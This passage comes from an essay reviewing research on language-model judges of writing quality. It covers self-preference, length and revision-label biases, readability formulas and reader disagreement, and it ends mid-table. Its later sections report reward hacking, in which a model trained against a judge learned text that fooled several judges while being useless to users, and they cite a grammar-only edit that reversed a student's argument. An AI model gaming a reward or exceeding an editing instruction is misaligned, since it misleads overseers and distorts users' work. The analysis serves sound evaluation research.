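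Judge models may also favour their own writing because it is predictable to them. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, whether or not the judge had written it. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts each successive word. If so, a judge would also favour equally predictable writing by someone else.

The story ratings partly support this. Tutone and colleagues found that the judge's scores on all eleven qualities fell as perplexity rose. The correlation was moderately strong for originality and novelty, so the judge tended to rate more predictable stories as more original. People also preferred more predictable stories, but less strongly, with a correlation of −0.23 between perplexity and how effective they found a story. Some predictability probably makes a text easier to read.

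But among the AI stories alone, the judge's scores had a very weak positive correlation with perplexity. This matters for a revision loop because nearly all the drafts after the first round are AI text. A judge might favour predictable model prose over a person's writing without favouring the most predictable of several model drafts. This is hard to test here because the team had to leave out the qualities on which every AI story got a perfect score.

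The last explanation is that the judge prefers its own work because that work is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics, factual questions and programming, where software can check which answer is right. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when those models were wrong, they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer their own wrong answer. Having the judge reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this problem.

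That result shows why a raw self-preference figure can exaggerate the bias, but it can't settle the question for prose, which has no answer key. Even a model that stands by its own wrong answers may not be favouring itself. It may lack the knowledge to spot anyone's mistakes on those questions, so a fair test would also check whether it accepts other models' wrong answers. For stories, the only available standard is human ratings, and people rated AI stories slightly higher on ten of the eleven qualities, mostly by amounts that could be chance. Part of the judge's preference may therefore be fair, but most of the differences in its ratings were bigger than those in people's ratings.

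If recognition is the main cause, using a different model as the judge should remove most of the bias. If familiarity is the cause, a different model helps only if it also has different expectations about text. Llama's scores for stories by five other developers' models suggest that models' expectations may often be similar. If the judge's own texts really are better, there is no bias to remove, and switching to a weaker judge would make the revision loop worse.

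The effect of a judge's bias toward a model's style also depends on who wrote the original. When the same model writes every draft, a constant bonus for its style raises all the scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. But when a person wrote the original, only the model's rewrites get the bonus, so the loop may accept the first rewrite even if readers would have preferred the original. This may be why GPT-4 and Gemini overrated their own rewordings of another system's translations.

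Changing the judge also changes which preferences the score reflects. *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction* (2025) had several models assess ten short stories and found that the models' evaluation profiles were statistically distinguishable. Ten stories are too few to describe each model's preferences reliably, but the result suggests that two revision loops with the same author model and different judges could revise the same story differently.

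### Length

Judges may also reward a text for being long. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested this with 23 answers that contained lists. They had GPT-4 reword the list items and added the reworded items to the original list, which made each answer longer but added no information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

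Pure repetition is easy to spot, though, and GPT-4 had more trouble with ordinary wordiness. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked a version of GPT-4 to answer the same questions normally, briefly or at length, and a GPT-4 judge compared the answers with the normal ones. Normal answers had a win rate of 50% by definition, while brief ones had 22.9% and long ones 64.3%. When the team estimated what the judge would have chosen if the answers had been equally long, the win rates ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

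Longer answers can also be more helpful, so neither the original range nor the correction measures only bias. A brief answer should lose if it leaves out a step the user needed, and the correction may remove some of that legitimate difference along with the bias.

Both experiments used judge models that are now outdated, but the ratings in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* suggest a related preference in a newer model. Llama's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration, meaning rich detail and full development, and not at all with its scores for surprise. People's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. An author model can hardly add vivid descriptions to a story without making it longer, although elaboration and length are not the same.

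In a loop, such a preference would strengthen revisions' tendency to add more than they remove. A word limit would stop the text from growing but would not change the preference. The author model can still cut a joke or an explanation to make room for more detail, and the judge may give the new draft a higher score.

### Telling the judge about a revision

A judge's score can also change when the prompt includes information about a text's origin. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, call one such effect refinement-aware bias. They compared the scores that judges gave the same revised answer depending on whether the prompt revealed that it was a revision. The scores differed, by amounts that varied between models.

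Information about who wrote a text can have a similar effect. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that both people and language models judge literary style more favourably when they believe a person wrote it. So a judge prompt that calls the text "the model's draft" might lower the score, and one that calls it "the improved version" might raise it, even though the text is the same.

Suppose a judge adds r points to any text labeled as a revision. The original draft gets no bonus, so the loop will accept the first revision unless its quality is more than r points lower. After that, the current draft and the new revision both get the bonus, so it cancels out. A constant refinement-aware bias would therefore matter in the first round, where it could cause the loop to replace the original with a worse revision.

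The bias would do more harm if it grew with the number of revisions, because each new draft would then have a small advantage over the last. This could have contributed to the inflated scores in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, but their judge also saw the earlier drafts and feedback, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of knowing that a draft was a revision.

Researchers could isolate the effect of calling a text a revision by swapping the labels on an original draft and its revision. The judge would be rewarding the claim of improvement if the scores followed the labels, and the changes themselves if the scores followed the text. A judge with a fresh context is not given the label, though it may still infer from polished prose that a text has gone through several drafts.

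### Good prose with deliberate damage

All these biases lead a judge to give a text points it doesn't deserve. A judge could have them and still protect readers if its score fell when a revision spoiled something good. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) tested this with five famous passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell. He made six worse versions of each by hand and had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 score them from 1 to 10 in five separate runs. A second model, QwQ, scored them once.

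| Change to the passage | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Common synonyms for distinctive words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| No metaphors or sensory detail | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic, neutral voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler, fragmented sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of the above | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The scores did fall, and they fell sharply when the damage was severe. DeepSeek R1 gave the originals 9 or 10, and it scored the versions with every kind of damage less than half as high. A loop with this judge should therefore reject a revision that damages good prose this severely, at least if the judge can compare it with the original.

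Small losses can be harder to detect. A loop might make dozens of edits like replacing Morrison's "spiteful" with "mean", and simplifying the vocabulary of a whole passage lowered the score by only 0.41 points. When DeepSeek R1 rescored the same benchmark texts, the standard deviation of its scores for each text averaged 0.33. In a single comparison, that variation could easily hide the loss of an author's word choice, and a minor gain elsewhere could outweigh it.

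The judge's explanations would not have revealed this. DeepSeek R1 often praised precise vocabulary in the good passages, but its scores depended about seven times more on sentence structure than on vocabulary. Moëll points out that a model's stated reasons may not match what drives its verdicts. An author model revising from the judge's written feedback might therefore focus on vocabulary and improve sentence structure only by accident.

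Readability formulas such as Flesch Reading Ease give text a higher score when its sentences are short, but this judge took off two points or more for short sentences. The penalty was justified here, since chopping up Fitzgerald's sentences destroys their rhythm. An instruction leaflet might benefit from shorter sentences, and revising it against a judge with the same preference could make them longer instead. Moëll damaged only literary prose, so his results don't show whether this would happen.

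But DeepSeek R1 doesn't simply reward difficult text. In a separate test with 30 texts, the news reports were the hardest to read by the usual formulas, at about a twelfth-grade level, and scored around 6 out of 10. The literary passages were at a seventh-grade level and scored 8 to 10.

How much a passage's score fell also depended on its author. A generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4, while simpler sentence structure lowered Fitzgerald's by 6.2. An average across authors can therefore hide large differences in how much a judge model penalizes the loss of a writer's style.

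The fame of the passages complicates these results. In its reasoning, DeepSeek R1 named the author or the work for four of the five literary passages in the larger set, and it may have scored them higher because of their reputation. Moëll wrote imitations of five authors with new characters and settings, and these averaged 7.8, compared with 9.3 for the originals. But as he acknowledges, an imitation of Morrison is probably worse than Morrison, so the difference can't measure the effect of recognition. Recognition might also explain why simpler vocabulary lowered the scores so little. Morrison's opening still begins with the house number 124 after the synonyms are substituted, so the judge could still recognize it.

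Drafts in a revision loop are almost never famous, so the judge can't use a text's reputation to detect damage. A more useful experiment would damage good but unknown texts and have both models and people rate the same versions. Moëll had no human ratings, so his results can't show whether vocabulary would affect readers' ratings as little as it affected the models'.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, are more confident about judge models. Their system breaks literary quality into cultural, emotional and philosophical dimensions, has the judge reconsider its assessment over several rounds, then validates the result independently. They tested it on 50 canonical stories, 30 works of pulp fiction and 20 stories by language models, and concluded that such evaluation can be reliable enough to measure where AI fiction falls short of human fiction.

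A structured judge may well be better than a single request for a score, and this result conflicts with the preference for AI stories that Tutone and colleagues found. The choice of stories could explain some of the difference, because Tutone and colleagues took their human stories from an internet forum, while half of Wang and Zhou's were established classics, which a judge may recognise. The scores on the three dimensions also correlated at 0.65 to 0.68. Wang and Zhou take this as evidence that the dimensions are distinct, but it means that any two share over 40% of their variation, which a general impression of each story could produce. Telling a classic from a pulp story also takes far less precision than choosing between two revisions of the same paragraph.

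## What readers value and what scoring criteria leave out

### Writing to a readability formula

People were revising text to raise a score long before language models existed. In 1948 Rudolf Flesch published Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that rates English text from 0 to 100, with higher scores for easier text:

Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Take another invented passage about bees:

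> Bees burn honey all winter because they shiver to keep warm. If a beekeeper takes too much in August, the colony may starve before March, even though the hive looked healthy in autumn.

A writer who wants a higher score can chop it up:

> Bees burn honey all winter by shivering to keep warm. If a beekeeper takes too much in August, the colony may starve before March, even if the hive looked healthy in autumn.

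| | Original | Chopped |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 33 | 30 |
| Sentences | 2 | 5 |
| Syllables | 46 | 41 |
| Words per sentence | 16.5 | 6.0 |
| Syllables per word | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 72 | 85 |

Shorter sentences account for 10.7 of the 13 extra points. Most of the rest comes from dropping the two-syllable words "because" and "even". Readers must now infer that shivering uses up the honey and that the beekeeper causes the famine, and the last sentence no longer makes its point. The score would still be 85 if the five sentences were in reverse order.

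Formulas like this became official targets. By 1979, two-thirds of the US states that required clear writing in consumer documents specified a formula score, according to *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (Duffy and U'Ren, 1982), a report for the US Navy. The Navy had an estimated 25 million pages of technical manuals and added or revised 400,000 a year, too many to test on sailors. Human judges were not a reliable substitute because they disagreed about which texts were clear. People use judge models today for much the same reasons.

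Duffy and U'Ren tested whether revising for a better score helps readers. They took eight passages from a standard reading test and simplified the words, the sentences or both. Simpler words lowered the estimated difficulty from a US school grade of 11.3 to 9.6, simpler sentences to 7.7, and both together to 5.5. Navy recruits read the versions in five experiments, which varied the time allowed, the kind of test and whether readers could consult the passage while answering.

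Improving the readability score by almost six grades had no practical effect on comprehension, with one exception. Simpler vocabulary helped weak readers who saw the questions only after handing back the passage, even though this change improved the score least.

The revisions had a good chance of working in these experiments. George Klare, a researcher who studied these formulas, had suggested that easier text makes little difference to people who are motivated, know the subject or have plenty of time. The recruits had little motivation and didn't know the subjects. Klare had also warned against "writing to the formula", or choosing any short word instead of a good one. Duffy and U'Ren therefore followed guidelines for readable writing and let the score improve as a result.

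Their explanation is that conscientious writers use plain words and short sentences but also organise their material well and give examples. Sentence length therefore predicts comprehension across existing texts, even if shortening the sentences in a particular text does little for its readers. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. In these experiments, the revisions raised the score and left quality about the same, with no measurable harm, so readers apparently coped with anything the shorter sentences left out.

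In *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts*, Davison and Kantor (1982) compared texts with their simplified adaptations. They concluded that the best adaptations came from people who worked as conscientious writers instead of fitting the text to a formula. Those writers considered the order of ideas and what the reader already knew, neither of which affects a formula's score. This was a case study without a comprehension test, and they called for experiments to find out what makes a text readable.

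In 1991, Britton and Gülgöz developed a way of revising texts by adding the connections that the original left readers to infer. In experiments, readers learned more from texts revised this way, especially if they knew little about the subject or had little motivation. Such revisions often make sentences longer, so they could easily lower a text's Flesch score.

Simpler text may still attract more readers. In 1947, Donald Murphy of the magazine *Wallace's Farmer* ran an article at a sixth-grade reading level in some copies of an issue and at a ninth-grade level in others, and 43% more people read the simpler version. The recruits had to read whatever the Navy gave them, so their results don't show whether people would choose to read a text or finish it.

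### A judge's prompt and a reader's questions

A judge model can assess much more than word and sentence length, but its prompt may still leave out things that matter to readers. Xu and colleagues published the prompt they used to score the writing in papers from their NanoResearch system. The judge read each finished paper in full and gave it one score from 1 to 10, based on readability, organisation, clear motivation, scientific tone and consistency with the requested style. A separate reviewer model guided the revisions.

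On the prompt's scale, a readable but rough draft gets a 5 or 6. A 7 or 8 requires clear, coherent and mostly polished writing, and a 9 or 10 requires polish, good structure and academic credibility. Once a draft is readable, it therefore gains further points largely through polish. This may suit a research paper, whose first readers are reviewers, but the prompt doesn't mention readers.

Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026), in *COWRITER*, asked readers more specific questions. Their system leads a person through planning, drafting and revising a text with a language model. Fourteen graduate students each wrote one blog post with it and another with an ordinary chat assistant. Five people then compared 30 pairs of posts by answering 19 questions about each pair. Three of the five had also written posts, but they didn't rate their own.

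The table compares the judge's prompt with the readers' questions and shows roughly how much of a text someone must read to assess each quality.

| Quality | Text needed | NanoResearch prompt | CoWriter questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and punctuation | A sentence | Only as part of "polished" | Yes |
| Suitable vocabulary | A sentence | Only as part of tone and style | Yes |
| Tone | A paragraph | Scientific | Friendly |
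| Links between sentences | A paragraph | Only as part of "coherent" | Yes |
| Natural rhythm | Several paragraphs | No | Yes |
| Clear structure | The whole text | Yes | Yes |
| A central theme throughout | The whole text | Partly, as clear motivation | Yes |
| Suitable length | The whole text | No | Yes |
| No needless repetition | The whole text | No | Yes |
| Enjoyment | The whole text | No | Yes |

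The readers preferred the posts written with CoWriter, most clearly for their fluency and interest. Most of the questions that favoured CoWriter most strongly were about the writer's self-expression and how human the style seemed. A judge using the NanoResearch prompt might have detected these differences, but the prompt didn't instruct it to reward them.

Amar and colleagues also gave the 19 questions to three recent models, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which compared 48 pairs. Their overall results were similar to people's, including a preference for CoWriter's storytelling and use of personal experience. This suggests that models can recognise some of what readers value when prompted to look for it, so a better rubric might fix part of the problem. But similar totals don't show that the models and the people preferred the same posts.

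Peer reviews provide some evidence of what models emphasise in practice. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed to a model. The model reviews put less weight on clarity and significance than the human ones, and more on reproducibility and scalability. Their scores also averaged about a point higher. Another model sorted the reviews' comments into categories, and the reviewers' prompts are unknown. But both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences between the papers can't explain the result.

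### Faults that build up over a text

A revision loop can more easily improve qualities that are visible in a single passage, because the judge can point to the fault and the author model can fix it there. Grammar and punctuation are the clearest example. They were the only rubric item on which human raters saw GPT-3.5's college essays keep improving.

A judge that scores each section separately can miss repetition. Suppose every section of a long article on beekeeping ends with a reminder to leave the bees enough honey. Each reminder is sensible and well written, so the judge could give every section full marks, but a reader would probably start skimming at the third reminder. Fixing this means cutting good sentences, which lowers a section's score if the rubric rewards a clear conclusion.

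Pace causes a similar problem. If every paragraph in a report gives a claim, evidence and an example in equal detail, the main point may not appear until page four. Each paragraph would score well, even if most readers had stopped by page two. Writers can check whether the main point comes across by asking readers to state it after one reading. They could give a judge model the same test, but it might find a point that a tired reader would miss.

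How readers judge even a single phrase may depend on the text around it. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers whether expressions in passages by people and models were original, made sense by themselves and made sense in context. The team also measured how rare each expression's word sequences were in a model's training data. About 91% of the ratings in the rarest quarter did not count the expression as creative.

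GPT-5 wrote one of the expressions that failed, "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The writers praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", a line made of common word sequences, and one of them valued how it foreshadows what comes later. A measure of rare wording would rank the failed expression above the praised one.

Model judges did much better than chance at identifying what the writers thought was original or out of place, but they had particular trouble with expressions that didn't fit their context. In a separate set of texts, their originality ratings also matched expert preferences better than the count of rare word sequences did.

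A judge can sometimes predict where readers will lose interest. CoWriter includes a fresh-context reviewer that receives the writer's goal and intended audience. In one published example, its review of a blog post about smartphones flagged three consecutive sentences of research summary as a place where a general reader would be likely to skim. The information about the audience probably helped the reviewer produce this useful comment.

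The reviewer diagnosed the problem correctly, but its fix was to insert another sentence before the third one. Of the four changes it proposed, three added text, one replaced a phrase and none cut anything. One review can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a correct diagnosis can still lead to a longer text.

### Which readers count

The gap between a judge model's score and a text's quality depends on whose ratings are used to measure quality. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) measured how much the choice of raters can matter. In the study, 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes and three now-outdated models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors.

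The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human passages with AI ones, without knowing which was which. They made 10,920 judgments, and none of the writers judged their own work. In one condition, the team gave the models instructions and examples. In the other, the team fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on an author's complete works.

The table gives the results for writing quality. An odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI passages, and one below 1 means they favoured the human ones. Kappa measures how much readers agreed beyond chance.

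| AI passages | Readers | Odds ratio (95% interval) | AI passage chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained writers | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | General readers | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues published the percentages for the fine-tuned passages, and these fit the relation

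odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

where p is the probability that a reader chooses the AI passage. The square appears because the odds ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one, which counts the same preference twice. Applying the relation to the prompted passages gives the table's other two percentages. The trained writers therefore preferred human prose by a little under 3 to 1, not the nearly 8 to 1 that an odds ratio of 0.13 suggests.

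The two groups still disagreed about the prompted passages. General readers slightly preferred the AI versions for quality and had no clear preference on how well the passages matched the author's style (odds ratio 1.06). The trained writers strongly favoured the human versions on style too (odds ratio 0.16). After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI versions on style, with odds ratios of 8.16 for the trained writers and 16.65 for the general readers.

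The reversal shows that the trained writers objected to the models' usual prose, not to all model writing. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers were less likely to choose prompted passages that the program rated as more machine-like, while general readers hardly penalised them. Stylistic features, particularly the density of clichés, explained about 16% of this effect, so cutting the clichés alone would probably not have won the trained writers over.

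Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons readers gave. Their study used the same design with 28 expert and 131 lay judges, so it isn't an independent replication. Lay judges mostly cited flow, organisation and clarity, and often said a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and how imagery and sentence structure served the meaning.

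They reported that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures are higher than the 73% and 58% implied by the earlier odds ratios, possibly because they count the majority verdict on each pair. If three readers each had a 73% chance of choosing the human passage, a majority would choose it about 82% of the time.

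These results weaken any claim that judge models simply have bad taste. The lay judges' reasons resemble the items in a typical rubric, such as clarity and organisation. If a judge model scores smooth AI prose above a trained writer's work, its ratings may be closer to the average general reader's than the trained writer's are. In the earlier notation, J = Q + B, the same score J can have a large error B when experts' ratings define Q and a small one when other readers' ratings do. A general newsletter should probably measure the error against its subscribers' ratings, whereas a literary magazine might use its editors'. A rubric learned from expert writing would favour the experts' preferences.

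Even within the right group of readers, members may disagree. General readers agreed with each other about the prompted passages only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.08). Their average preference for AI prose was clear because the sample was large, but it is a poor guide to what any one person likes. A judge that learned the average perfectly would still, in many comparisons, choose the passage an individual reader liked less. The trained writers agreed more, with a kappa of 0.41, but their agreement was still far from complete.

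This doesn't show that judge models are unbiased. In Tutone and colleagues' study of stories, the judge favoured AI writing on most qualities more than a mixed group of ordinary readers did, and no survey has shown that readers share the GPT models' preference for literary nonsense. The passages in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment were also at most 450 words long. General readers may prefer smooth, familiar prose at that length but tire of it over a whole book, which the experiment did not test.

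Both groups preferred the fine-tuned passages, so someone running a revision loop may not have to choose between pleasing experts and pleasing everyone else. But a loop that only revises a model's usual prose might not produce the kind of writing that pleases both.

### What editing does to a writer's voice and meaning

A person who wrote the first draft also has a claim to decide what counts as an improvement. Abdulhai and colleagues compared how people and models revise the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received written feedback from an expert and revised their work. The team gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

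The students made small, varied changes, while the models made larger changes that all shifted the essays in a similar direction. To measure this, the team converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the positions of the drafts and revisions. The models moved the essays into a region that contained none of the human versions.

The models also replaced much more of the vocabulary than the students did. The team compared how often each word appeared before and after revision, using a measure that is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the texts share no words. The students' revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays' meaning least, averaged 0.48 in a general revision, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

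When asked for general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models' revisions made the essays less personal and more formal. They also increased positive emotional words by 37–54% and negative ones by 24–38%. Asking the models for minimal edits made little difference, and pronouns still fell by 31–56% while adjectives rose by 40–87%.

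Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, instructed to correct only the grammar, changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready". The edit removed the student's "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so the reason now supports the opposite conclusion. In another essay, Gemini cut a joking reference to *Back to the Future* and wrote instead about "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement".

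Readers didn't rate the revised essays, so these measurements can't show that the essays became worse. The students' own revisions aren't a perfect standard. Students may have made few changes because revising is tedious, and some of the expert feedback concerned evidence and reasoning, which could justify more analytical language. But a writer who asks for grammar corrections doesn't expect a different conclusion, even if the result reads well.

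Good feedback seems to limit the damage, since the shifts in emotional language were larger when the models revised without the expert's comments. The goal wasn't to raise a score, and the models revised each essay only once, so the study can't show whether the changes would accumulate over several rounds.

A fresh-context judge can't detect this kind of change. A confident essay in favour of self-driving cars may get a good score from a judge that wasn't told the student had argued against them. To protect a writer's meaning, a revision loop needs a separate check that compares the new draft with the original. That check can leave out the earlier scores and feedback, since seeing them may inflate the judge's ratings.

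Writers may not object to the changes. In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. A randomly selected 55 were allowed to use GPT-4o mini, and about half of them relied on it heavily. According to a GPT-4o judge, the proportion of neutral essays was 69% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. The heavy users chose to rely on it, so they may have held weaker opinions to begin with.

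The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without a model rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. Satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown the loss of voice.

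## Training a model against a judge's score

A revision loop changes only the text being revised. Reinforcement learning uses the same cycle of drafting and scoring to change the model itself, so a judge's mistakes can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

### How scores change the model

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The author model writes several drafts for the same request, the judge model scores them, and a formula compares each score with the rest of the group:

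Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of draft i, usually called its reward. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the words in drafts with a positive A slightly more likely and the words in drafts with a negative A slightly less likely. This repeats with new requests, each time starting from the adjusted model.

Suppose four newsletter paragraphs about bees score 13, 14, 14 and 17 out of 20. Their A values are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67, so training shifts the model towards the last one. If that paragraph earned its points by giving an exact temperature but left out a good line about the empty hive, training makes both choices more likely, because the formula doesn't identify which words earned the points. Over thousands of requests, the model makes a habit of the features that most reliably accompany high scores.

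Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small preferences. Scores of 16.7, 16.8, 16.8 and 17.1 would give the same four values. Late in training, when the drafts are about equally good, a slight bias in the judge can therefore change the model as much as a real fault did at the start.

Training optimizes for the score far more strongly than a few rounds of revision do. APRES revises a paper for up to 120 iterations, while the judge in a single training run described below scored over a million drafts. A trained model also applies what it learned from earlier texts to each new one, whereas in a revision loop the author model has to find out again what raises the score. Training can even make the model routinely write a kind of text that it would almost never have written before, and that picking the best of a few drafts would almost never find.

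*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the danger with nearly the same model as the earlier J = Q + B, but adds random noise as a third term. The failure, usually called reward hacking, occurs when training increases the bias B while the true quality Q stalls or falls.

The same judge can support both training and revision. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a judge returns a score and comments for each rubric item. The training reward is the sum of the scores divided by the maximum, and the comments guide a separate revision procedure.

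### A small model near the top of a leaderboard

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning judges, which write out an analysis before giving a score, are safer to train against. They used a stronger model in place of people, as in the experiments behind the over-optimisation curves. This reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

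The reference judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce those scores. Some learned only from the scores, while others also learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. The team then trained three small author models against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the reference judge score the author models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

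With judges that didn't reason, the training score rose almost to the maximum, while the reference score peaked and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Most of the reasoning judges that had learned from the reference judge's analysis seemed to solve the problem.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge (100 = complete) | Did the reference score stay high? |
|---|---|---|
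| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, without the reference judge's analysis | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, with that analysis | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, with that analysis | 89.3 | Yes |

The judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge slightly more than either successful judge did, but it failed in training. Agreement on finished answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well a judge will work when a model is trained against its scores.

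Llama 3.1 8B, a small and by then dated model, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, after training against the 4B reasoning judge. The score is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the model's output to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Llama scored higher than DeepSeek R1 (89.2%), Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (72.5%), and slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

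When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model had learned to produce text that judges greatly overrate and that would have been useless to the person who made the request. The model did this consistently in more than 100 examples. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions several times to target the problem didn't help.

A high win rate from a model judge can therefore be almost unrelated to quality, even on a benchmark that was not used in training. Checking one judge with another did not help much. The outputs fooled the judge used in training, the stronger reference judge, and GPT-4.1, which used a different prompt and compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them. But the reference judge and GPT-4.1 are both OpenAI models, so they may share more weaknesses than judges from different developers would. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the text,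 which takes a person only a few minutes.

This is an extreme case that took a lot of training. The reference score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, apparently once training had produced a strategy that worked. The other two author models did less well on the benchmark. A five-round loop is unlikely to produce such an extreme result, but a short trial of a training method could also miss the problem.

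### When the rubric is incomplete

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse text. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. Stronger judges made fewer mistakes. But in the experiment, frontier judges favored the trained model over its untrained version when they used the rubric, while similar judges favored the untrained version when they compared the answers without one. If a rubric doesn't cover precision, relevance or concision, a model can meet every criterion while getting worse at them.

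Some of the qualities listed in the rubric can suffer too. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that certain component scores systematically fell as the total rubric score rose. Models favoured the qualities that the rubric covered most heavily. In the bee example, training on a rubric with three items on detail and one on brevity would probably produce longer paragraphs.

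In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical questions raised coverage of the rubric by 5 points but lowered appropriateness, which the reward did not include, by 28 points. When judges from two model families compared the medical answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's. The results were more encouraging for writing and dialogue, where both judges preferred the trained model. Either the rubrics for writing had fewer gaps or both judges favored what training had added, and only human readers could settle which explanation is right.

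### Rewards learned from people's preferences and edits

Several teams have tried to build human judgment into the reward, though what they then asked people to check varies.

*R2-Write* (2026) reports that three experts agreed with model judges' rubric evaluations about 90% of the time on 100 creative and report-writing cases. But the experts saw each judge's score and reasons before deciding whether they agreed, which makes agreement more likely than if they had scored the texts themselves. The check also tested the judges, so it can't show whether people prefer what a model writes after training.

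*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) started from more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations in which professional screenwriters had picked the better one. The researchers first asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each pair in both orders and kept the pairs where it agreed with the screenwriters both times. About 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, remained. Random guessing would have kept about a quarter, so Gemini predicted the screenwriters' choices only weakly.

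The finished reward model, which explains its choice before making it, agreed with human judgments 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team reports that a 72-billion-parameter model trained on this reward wrote better stories than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because screenwriters are expensive, the reward model's training data also included pairs that several language models had labelled unanimously. These pairs gave it more examples to learn from but may also have taught it the preferences those models share.

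Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, learned a reward from editors' changes instead. They used 1,282 paragraphs written by a language model and then edited by an expert to remove clichés, needless explanation and similar faults. Each original and its edited version give a direct example of an improvement, because they have the same subject and differ mainly in the editor's changes.

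The team tested the resulting reward model on five sets of comparisons. The table gives the percentage of the model's verdicts that matched people's, alongside results for a program that only detects AI text and two models that are now outdated.

| Comparison | Reward model | AI detector | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human against AI text | 99.8 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 67.7 |
| Long stories | 80.6 | 72.6 | 56.2 | 85.4 |
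| AI drafts and experts' edits | 72.6 | 56.5 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
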